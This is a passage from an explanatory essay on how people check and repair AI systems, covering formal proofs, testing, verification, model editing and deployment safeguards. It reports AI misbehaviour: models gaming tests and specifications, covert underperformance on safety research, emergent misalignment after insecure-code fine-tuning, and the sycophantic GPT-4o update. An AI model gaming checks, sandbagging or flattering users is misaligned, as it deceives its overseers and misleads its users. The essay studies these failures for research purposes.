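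- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The last question mattered because Lean's official checker had once contained a bug that could have let a false proof through. Its developers fixed it within four hours of finding it, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局!Lean官方认证:Claude证明无误* (2026) ("Grand finale for the Riemann hypothesis! Lean officially certifies that Claude's proof is correct"). The same article reports that compiling the code took about 100 gigabytes of memory, but one independent checker then verified the exported proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three. The exported file contained no executable code, so the proof could not interfere with its own test the way some of Sakana's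 kernels had.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying them. He is right that a certificate gives no insight into why a theorem is true. But this authority is unusual because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, even using a checker they wrote themselves.

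### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement says what people wanted it to say.

Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version covers all "natural numbers". It looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since no proof of a false statement would compile. A statement that is too easy to prove would be worse. If someone had written "n is a multiple of 4" instead of "n is 3 or more", Lean would accept a short proof, because Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century.

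People can also misjudge what a proof covers without anyone having made a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is an intermediate result.

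The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and relies on definitions that many people have used. By contrast, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions underlie the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced it had formally proved. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the definitions determine what the list contains. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the most exotic groups on it were defined correctly. He thinks the best evidence by far for the definitions is that Axiom's proof went through. That is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as a missing group, but much weaker evidence against errors that would make it too easy to prove.

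### Proofs about programs

Software developers can use the same kind of checker if they can state exactly what a program should do. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests cover only the inputs they try, while the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

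EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 places where a fuzz test enters a library, the test program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The libraries may still contain other bugs.

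"Does not crash" is easy to specify because it means the same thing for every program. A specification of what a particular program should do is much easier to get wrong. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. An AI that searches for any program with an acceptable proof could exploit such a gap just as it might exploit a faulty test.

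Many of the rules that software should follow have never been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with these implicit rules, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. For example, an online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice has a logic bug but doesn't crash. Anthropic's team tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

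Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification and the right model of the program's surroundings. They write for a company that sells verification services and so have an interest in this conclusion, but Buzzard's examples from mathematics support it.

### Measurements and second opinions

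Engineers who cannot write an exact specification may still have a goal they can measure, as the Princeton group did. They have to decide in advance where and under what conditions a design must work, or they may end up with something like Thompson's circuit.

If there is no measurable goal either, developers can use differential testing, in which they give the same input to several systems built to do the same job and investigate any disagreement. In ordinary software, comparing the two cosmology packages exposed coding errors in the Dark Energy Survey's calculations.

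In 2017 researchers applied the idea to neural networks with *DeepXplore*, a program that searches for inputs on which networks disagree. It starts with an input on which they agree, such as a picture that two networks label as a car. It then adjusts the picture, rather than the weights as in training, to raise one network's score for "car" and lower the other's until their answers differ. Users can add constraints to keep the picture realistic.

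DeepXplore also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left idle. Programmers usually judge a set of tests by how many lines of code it runs, but this measure is almost useless for a network, because one random picture was often enough to run every line while activating less than 10 per cent of the neurons. Across 15 networks, DeepXplore found an average of about one disagreement per second on an ordinary laptop, and nobody had to label the pictures.

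A disagreement does not show which network is wrong. If four networks classify pump 14 as healthy and a fifth predicts a breakdown, the fifth may be malfunctioning, or it may be the only one that detected an early sign of bearing failure. A developer who always sided with the majority would discard unexpected valid solutions along with the errors. Agreement between networks, as with retrained copies of a single network, may only mean that they share a shortcut.

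Differential testing is more informative when people have a good reason to trust one of the systems. Amazon Web Services uses it for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They compare its behaviour with that of the production code. When the two differ, the engineers have good reason to suspect the production code first.

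### Adding rain to the picture

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. A tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the change had that effect. The tester does not need to know the right output for either input.

Take a network that steers a car from camera pictures. Nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for each picture, but light rain shouldn't change it much. A tester can write this as a relation:

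|angle for the picture − angle for the same picture with rain| ≤ 2 degrees

The tester then adds artificial rain to some pictures and runs the network on both versions. In this invented example, negative angles mean left and positive angles mean right:

| Scene | Angle when dry | Angle with rain | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.5° | 0.9° | 0.4° | Pass |
| Gentle left bend | −6.0° | −5.1° | 0.9° | Pass |
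| Bridge | −1.0° | 8.5° | 9.5° | Fail |
| Sharp right bend | −12.0° | −11.6° | 0.4° | Pass |

On the bridge, at least one of the two angles must be badly wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing the correct angle. But on the sharp right bend, the network steers left both times, which would take the car off the road, and still passes the test. A metamorphic test detects only inconsistency, so it misses errors that are the same in both versions.

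Testers also have to choose the relation and the tolerance. With a limit of 0.3 degrees, all four scenes would fail, mostly over differences too small to matter. The relation can also be wrong. If the artificial rain included a deep puddle in the lane, steering round it might be correct, but the test would report it as a fault.

Real networks fail tests of this kind. DeepXplore reports a picture on which a driving network from the chip maker Nvidia correctly turned left. When the picture was darkened slightly, the network turned right, towards a guardrail. DeGrave and colleagues' experiment with the markers on chest X-rays was in effect a metamorphic test too, since swapping the markers should not have changed the diagnosis.

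### Proving something about the network itself

These tests cover only the pictures somebody tries. Formal verification of a network aims to prove that a property holds for every input in some range, for instance that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1 per cent will never alter a given picture's label.

The difficulty comes from the neurons' activation functions, and a network with two neurons is enough to show it. A common activation function, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let the network be

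a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output = a + b

and suppose that someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method is to work out the range of each neuron separately. Both a and b can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so their sum appears to reach 2, and the proof fails. In fact a and b are never positive at the same time. To make use of that, the verifier has to split the problem:

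- if x is zero or more, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the output is at most 1
- if x is zero or less, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1.

The two cases together prove the property. But each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may require another split, which doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every such network would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Good verifiers avoid most of the splits by calculating tighter ranges, but they aren't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

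An annual competition gives an idea of the networks researchers now try to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems, each with a time limit, involving 553 networks with between about 100 and 138 million weights. The ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions are among the smaller ones, with about 13,000 weights and only five inputs. The largest network is an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs, and it has less than a fiftieth of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool could verify it.

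Many of the problems test whether a small change to a picture can alter its label. Others test whether a controller keeps a machine stable or whether a network obeys a safety rule. A new format for writing specifications also allows properties that involve running the same network more than once. A verifier could in principle use it to prove a relation like the one about rain for every picture in a range, but somebody would first have to describe all the permitted kinds of rain mathematically. A verifier can prove that small changes to a picture won't alter a diagnosis, but it can't prove that the diagnosis is right, because no one can write a formula over pixels that means "this patient has pneumonia".

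The verifiers are also programs and can have bugs. When a tool reports that a property fails, it has to supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers check this by running the network on that input. When a tool reports that a property holds, there is no such simple check, and the organisers usually discover a wrong answer only if another tool finds an input that breaks the property. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. Under these rules, a tool called vibecheck, written in two months with Claude Code, came second among 13 entrants. The organisers could rank it without understanding how Claude had arrived at its code, but the ranking does not prove that the code is sound.

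### From theorems to open-ended judgement

These checks suggest a rough order of tasks, from those where people can confirm a surprising but valid result cheaply to those where they may never be able to:

| Kind of result | How people can confirm it | Main cost | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem with an agreed formal statement | Run several proof checkers | Minutes to hours of computing, once the proof is formal | Very little |
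| Theorem that needs many new definitions | Run proof checkers and have experts read the definitions | Expert time | A definition that makes the theorem too easy |
| Program that must not crash | Prove it for a model of the computer | Weeks of work by an AI | Differences between the model and the real machine |
| Program that must do what its users want | Test it, and prove whatever rules people can write down | Working out the rules | Rules that nobody thought of |
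| Physical design with a measurable goal | Build it and measure it | Fabrication and equipment | Conditions that nobody measured |
| Prediction about the world | Wait, and compare many predictions with events | Time, and the risk of acting too late | A shortcut that fails when conditions change |
| Diagnosis or other expert reading | Follow up the patient, or ask several specialists | Follow-up, specialists' time | Mistakes that the specialists share |
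| Research proposal or open-ended advice | Ask experts, or try it | Possibly years | Good ideas that the experts reject |

The order is approximate. A simple antenna is much easier to confirm than a subtle program, and a gravitational-wave detector belongs near the bottom because nobody can build one just to test a design.

A task's place in the table can also change. Hales recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Most long proofs used to depend on a few patient referees, but many can now be formalised and so move to the top of the table. Diagnosis can't move up in the same way, because more computing will not reveal what was wrong with a patient if nobody followed the case up.

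Tasks whose results are hard to check are no less suited to AI, but surprising results are harder to use in them. A mathematician can accept a bizarre proof from a model that is often wrong, because a proof checker will reject the bad ones with almost no effort. But someone who receives a bizarre research proposal from the same model has to decide whether it is worth a year of work.

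## Why does correcting one fault often cause another?

A failed check shows that a network is wrong, but not how to fix it. Pomerleau knew why his network had swerved at the bridge, but his first attempt to fix it made things worse, and his second worked only until the road changed width. Developers of larger networks go through the same process, usually knowing less about the cause.

### Finding the cause

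Some faults disrupt training, so that the error stops falling or grows out of control. Researchers have built tools that record quantities such as the error and the gradients during training and use them to predict what kind of mistake the developer has made. Many of these tools are classifiers trained on examples of faulty runs.

Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, tested how well this approach works on unfamiliar programs. Jahan put faults into 38 deep learning programs from Stack Overflow and recorded 5,542 training runs. A simple classifier then used the first five passes through the training data to identify which of four kinds of fault a run contained. Its average success rate across the four kinds was 46.9 per cent on programs it had seen in training and 27.9 per cent on programs it had not. Guessing would give 25 per cent, which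 is within the margin of error of the second result.

The classifier had mostly learned to recognise the programs. A classifier given the same measurements could identify which of the 38 programs was running with 62 per cent accuracy, against less than 3 per cent for guessing. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed the link between each label and its individual run. With six kinds of fault, the classifier still scored 41 per cent, compared with 47 per cent with the true labels and 17 per cent for guessing. Knowing which faults were common in each program was enough to score almost as well as with the true labels, much as knowing the hospital was nearly enough to predict pneumonia.

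A more powerful classifier made the gap larger. With the measurements that the existing tool DEFault collects, a simple classifier did 8.8 points worse on unfamiliar programs than on familiar ones, and a random forest did 34 points worse.

Detecting a runaway error was much easier. Of the 219 runs in which the error exploded, 211 did so in the first pass through the data. A classifier that also measured how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move could detect such runs in unfamiliar programs with an AUC of 0.977. So a tool may reliably warn a developer that the error has exploded without identifying the cause. The faults were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to identify. Such a tool would not have helped Pomerleau, because his training run went smoothly even though the resulting network followed the grass.

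Even developers with full access to a model may not find the cause of a fault. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a drop in the quality of GPT-6 Astra's work on some safety research had grown during training, and that the company had not found the exact cause.

### A known cause and half a remedy

Cosmologists train neural networks on simulated universes to estimate properties of the real one from how its matter is spread out. Simulations that go beyond the standard cosmological model take a lot of computation. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network on 22,000 standard simulations, then fine-tuned it on far fewer simulations in which neutrinos, very light particles, have mass. In the best cases, this cut the number of non-standard simulations they needed by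 almost a factor of ten.

With one way of summarising the data, however, the fine-tuned network was worse than a network trained from scratch at estimating the mass of the neutrinos and σ₈, a measure of how clumpy matter is. Heavier neutrinos make matter less clumpy on small scales, so the two are easy to confuse. In the standard simulations the neutrinos had no mass, and the network had learned to attribute small-scale differences to σ₈. It had to unlearn part of this during fine-tuning. The researchers measured how much each scale contributed to each estimate and found that the small scales now influenced the estimate of neutrino mass, while their effect on the estimate of σ₈ had reversed.

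The paper reports a partial remedy, although the French technology site Clubic's *L'IA donne les bonnes réponses, mais personne ne sait vraiment pourquoi* (2026) ("AI gives the right answers, but nobody really knows why") reported that the researchers had found the cause but did not yet know how to fix the problem. During the first stage of training, the team gave the network a spare output that the objective ignored, so that fine-tuning could use it for the neutrino mass. This reduced the damage compared with two other designs but did not eliminate it. Training from scratch would avoid the problem but would require the extra simulations that the team was trying to do without.

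These two estimates got worse, but the total error over all the quantities still fell, so anyone who judged the method by its overall score would have seen only an improvement.

### No line to correct

Suppose an ordinary program triples its input, and a customer wants an input of 5 to give 16 instead. A programmer can add the line "if x is 5, return 16", and every other output stays the same. The model y = wx can't make such an exception, because it multiplies every input by the same w. Training it further on the pair (5, 16) moves w from 3 to 3.2, after which an input of 2 gives 6.4 and an input of 10 gives 32.

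A network with more weights can learn the exception more narrowly. But gradient descent calculates each change only from the examples it is given, without accounting for how the change affects the network's outputs on other inputs. The developer can include some of those inputs in the training data, but never all of them.

Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google named this problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper about machine learning systems in everyday use. If the water company's network predicts breakdowns from vibration and temperature, and engineers install better thermometers, the retrained network may rely more on temperature and less on vibration. Its predictions can then change even for a pump whose temperature readings are the same as before. The principle also applies to step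 sizes, the choice of training examples and almost any other setting.

Repairs to ordinary software have side effects too, and programmers limit them by dividing a program into parts with clearly defined jobs. Sculley and colleagues argue that this is hard with machine learning, because people use it precisely when they cannot define the job without data.

Fixing a model can cause new errors if other people are already correcting for its fault. Say the network overstates the risk for old pumps by 20 points, and the maintenance department routinely subtracts 20. If the developers fix the network and the department keeps subtracting, its figures will be 20 points too low. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem in chains of models where each one corrects the output of the one before. Improving any single model can make the whole system worse, so it isn't safe to improve one on its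 own. They also warn that users the developers don't know about may have built something on top of the model's output.

### Sixty fixed, forty broken

A developer can measure these side effects by comparing the old and new models case by case. Take a test with 1,000 cases, on which the old model gets 900 right and the new one 920:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
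| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model has fixed 60 cases and broken 40. The broken cases, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, are called negative flips. They make up half of the new model's 80 errors, and users are most likely to notice them because these cases used to work. You can't tell from the two scores how many negative flips there are, since the scores would also be 900 and 920 if the new model had fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 80.

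In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip, here 4 per cent. They compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the pictures in a standard test, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If each network was right on half of the pictures where they differed, replacing one with the other would break about 5.2 per cent of cases with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with a modern one broke about 3 per cent of cases.

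The same thing happens when companies update language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of fairly small models with published weights. They divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, so their rate for the example above would be 40 out of 900, or 4.4 per cent. Across five updates and six tests, the rate ranged from 2.6 to 55.2 per cent. Four of the results were:

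| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Short programs | +18.3 | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Multiple-choice questions | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Some of these losses are less serious than they look. On a hard multiple-choice test, an old model's right answer may have been a lucky guess, so losing it does not mean the new model knows less. Qwen's low rate on school mathematics is probably closer to what users of a dependable system would see, because the old model was already right about nine times out of ten. Even there, the new version got 31 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly.

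Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that a particular answer had flipped, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. No sign worked best on every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. With the better sign in each of three trials, this repaired 29 to 40 per cent of the negative flips. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, because the old model was wrong on some of the requests sent back to it.

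### Retraining without losing right answers

Training a new network from scratch lets developers correct the data that caused a fault, but it also gives chance a new opportunity to move the errors around. Yan and colleagues tried to prevent this by including the old model in the objective. Their method, focal distillation, uses

objective = error on the right answers + λ × weight × distance from the old model's outputs

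where λ sets how much the old model matters overall. The weight is α for every training case, plus an extra β for cases that the old model got right. The new network therefore pays a higher price for departing from the old one where the old one was right.

The researchers retrained the same design of network on the same pictures and compared several approaches. The old model's error rate was 30.24 per cent, except in the last row, where a group of networks replaced both the old and the new model:

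| Approach | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra emphasis on cases the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Averaging a group of networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

The second approach was unreliable. On another collection of pictures, it raised the negative flip rate from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent. Focal distillation removed well over half of the flips on both collections with a small loss of accuracy. The group of networks did best but had nearly 16 times as many weights, so it takes much more computation to run.

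Copying the old model protects its right answers even when it reached them for the wrong reasons, and these figures would not show this drawback. If a pneumonia detector is right about a patient because it recognises the hospital, a new network that imitates its output may learn to recognise the hospital too.

A more cautious repair leaves the answering model unchanged and only adds the option of declining to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) takes this approach for questions about pictures. This method cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it can withhold a right answer, so the researchers set the threshold for declining according to how many right answers would be withheld.

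### Editing a single fact

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so a developer who wants to correct one outdated fact may prefer to calculate new values for a few weights directly. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a well-known method for doing this, ROME, in 2022. To find where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a researcher scrambles the model's activity for the words "Eiffel Tower", restores the original activity in one place at a time, and notes which restorations bring back the right answer. ROME then changes weights in a layer where restoring the activity had a strong effect.

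In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether this search shows where to make the change. They found that its results barely predicted which layer would be best to edit, and that they could change a fact by editing layers far from where it seemed to be stored. This could happen if, for example, one layer adds 5 to the model's score for "Paris" and another adds 1. The search will point to the first layer, but an engineer can overturn the answer at either one by making it subtract 10 instead.

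The edit can also disturb other information stored in the model. In the small example of superposition, dogs, rain and Tuesday shared neurons A and B, with activities of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose that a later neuron multiplies the activities of A and B by one weight each and adds the results, and an engineer wants its total for rain to go up by 1. The smallest change that does this adds −0.5 to the weight for A and 0.87 to the weight for B, but the totals for dogs and Tuesday then each go down by 0.5. The engineer could keep the total for dogs the same by leaving the weight for A alone and adding 1.15 to the weight for B, but the total for Tuesday would then go down by 1. With two weights and three features, the engineer can't change one total without changing at least one of the others. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so any two features usually overlap less,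 but it also stores far more features.

An edit can also change too little. If one moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and within walking distance of the Colosseum. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested them in 2023 with about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A language model may have learned the tower's city and country separately, whereas a database can store the city once and work out the country from it.

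The damage from repeated edits also accumulates. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that models edited one fact after another gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, until their performance collapsed. Editing may be acceptable for a few urgent corrections, but the methods they tested are a poor way to maintain a model for years.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

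Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it takes much less computation than retraining, and developers can use it to change broad behaviour as well as single facts. But it is hard to control how much it changes. When KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack, fine-tuning changed too little, and new variations on the ring still beat it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case in which fine-tuning changed far too much.

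Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave answers the researchers judged misaligned about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model never did. It said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Because they had selected the questions, 20 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

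*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The model learned to write insecure code from the educational examples too, but in those the person asking wanted it. Perhaps, then, the model learned from the original examples something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and applied it to other subjects.

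Later work partly supports this explanation. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the damage, so the side effect was easy to repair once someone had noticed it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether the damage was avoidable. They varied the training schedule to look for weights that fitted the narrow task equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no convincing examples. They also found that the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some of the side effects therefore depend on what the model was like beforehand, and could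 not be identified from the new training examples alone.

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The paper notes that the effect appears in models of different families and sizes, even when fine-tuning makes only a very simple kind of change to the weights. But it cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The existence of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

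### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI made a change to it that caused a fault on a much larger scale. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The new one was meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data, but it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

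OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An invented example shows how this could change the model's behaviour without anyone intending it. A user announces a plan to quit work tomorrow and live off a lottery system, and the model considers two answers:

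| Answer | Main score | Thumbs-up score | Total if weighted 80:20 | Total if weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risk | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest answer under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, although neither answer's individual scores have changed. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that together the changes may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

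The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up clicks and how often people use the product. Training had already pushed the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the model was earning them by flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

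The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talked to the model before launch. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the good test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the version Khaleej Times published, four employees said that users preferred a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds, from the same investigation,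 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, which would mean that the people doing the vibe check had explicitly identified the fault.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

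OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, published on 2 May, it still described only what "may have played a part" in causing the problem. OpenAI could act without settling the question because it had kept the old weights and knew how that version behaved. Restoring the old weights also undid whatever the update had improved.

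## How are deployed systems maintained when nobody fully understands them?

Developers of trained systems depend on several precautions, including keeping the old weights, as OpenAI did. Most come from ordinary software engineering, where engineers also know the code. Developers of neural networks often have to rely on these precautions in place of such knowledge, and each one lets some faults through.

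### Old failures and small trials

Suppose the water company's network once missed a breakdown because a sensor had frozen at its last reading. The engineers can save that recording with the right answer and test every later version of the network on it. A collection of such cases, called a regression suite, catches old faults that come back. This happens often with retrained networks, because a new version usually gets some cases wrong that the old one got right.

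Programmers normally expect ordinary software to pass its whole test suite. A retrained network will seldom pass all of several thousand cases, so its developers have to decide how many failures to accept and which cases must never fail. The suite misses any kind of failure that has not happened yet. It also becomes less useful if developers train the network on the saved cases, because the network may then learn those particular recordings, much as KataGo apparently learned particular rings of stones.

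To look for new faults, developers can release a version to a small share of users first. How much they learn depends on the number of uses. If a fault appears independently in a fraction p of uses, then

chance of seeing no failure in n uses = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A staged release catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects one use in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 uses has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, and a trial of 20,000 has a 14 per cent chance. A staged release also works only if someone recognises the failure. The people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic model before its full release encountered the flattery but seemed to like it.

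A company can run the new version alongside the old one on the same live inputs, but show staff only the old version's outputs. Engineers then compare the two sets of outputs to learn where the versions differ, though this doesn't tell them which one is right or how people would have reacted to the new one.

### Watching the inputs

Once a system is in use, the right answers often arrive late or never, so developers monitor the inputs instead. Suppose the pumps' vibration readings averaged 4.0 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the company has 100 pumps that vary independently, the daily average across all of them should have a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05. An average of 4.3 is then six standard deviations above normal, so something has changed, perhaps the type of sensor.

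Monitoring of this sort might have warned Pomerleau at the bridge, but only if he had monitored the corner of the picture where the grass disappeared, because the overall brightness might hardly have changed. Monitoring everything, however, causes frequent false alarms. If each of 50 separate measurements has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, the chance of at least one that day is about 40 per cent, and staff soon learn to ignore them.

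Input monitoring also misses changes in what the inputs mean. If the company switches to cheaper bearings that fail at vibration levels the old ones tolerated, the readings will look normal while the predictions get worse. Engineers can discover this only by comparing predictions with later breakdowns.

### After a failure

In 2016 a Tesla controlled by its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, hit a truck in Florida that the system had failed to detect. Toyota was already paying for research at MIT into cars that could explain their actions afterwards, according to MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*.

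Even when engineers can't explain a failure, they can learn a good deal about it from a record of the inputs, the exact version of the network, its output and what the people involved did. They can rerun the failed case and change one part of the image at a time to see what affects the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays. But somebody has to notice the failure first. If a pneumonia detector misses a case and the patient later goes to another hospital, perhaps nobody will link that visit to the detector's mistake.

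A single incident is also weak evidence of how often a system fails. Karl Iagnemma, whose company nuTonomy was developing automated taxis, worried that people would take one accident as proof that "the developers were reckless". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he was right that calculating a failure rate requires counting the uneventful journeys too.

Restoring the old version is the fastest repair for a fault that an update introduced, because it requires no diagnosis. The developers need the old weights and the code and settings that went with them. Rolling back doesn't fix a fault that both versions share, and it can cause trouble if other systems have adapted to the new version.

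Developers can also restrict what a system can do. The water company might let its network call out an engineer but not shut down a pump. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). These limits reduce the harm from errors of any kind, including those nobody foresaw, but they do not detect errors. They also often depend on a person paying attention. Tesla told drivers to watch the road while using Autopilot, yet in the Florida crash neither the system nor the driver braked.

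### The cost of correcting every surprise

These precautions make it easy to treat any unexpected output as an error by the network. The network may have raised the alarm about pump 14 because it detected a vibration that is an early sign of bearing failure. If the engineer finds nothing wrong, the staff record a false alarm, and the next round of training includes the recording with the label "healthy". After a few such corrections, gradient descent will have reduced the network's reliance on that vibration, and the staff will have lost a useful warning.

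Even if the company believes the alarm and replaces the bearing, it could stop getting the warning in future. The pump does not break down, so the company's records show the vibration followed by months of normal running. A network trained on those records may learn that the vibration is harmless, just as intensive care made asthma look protective.

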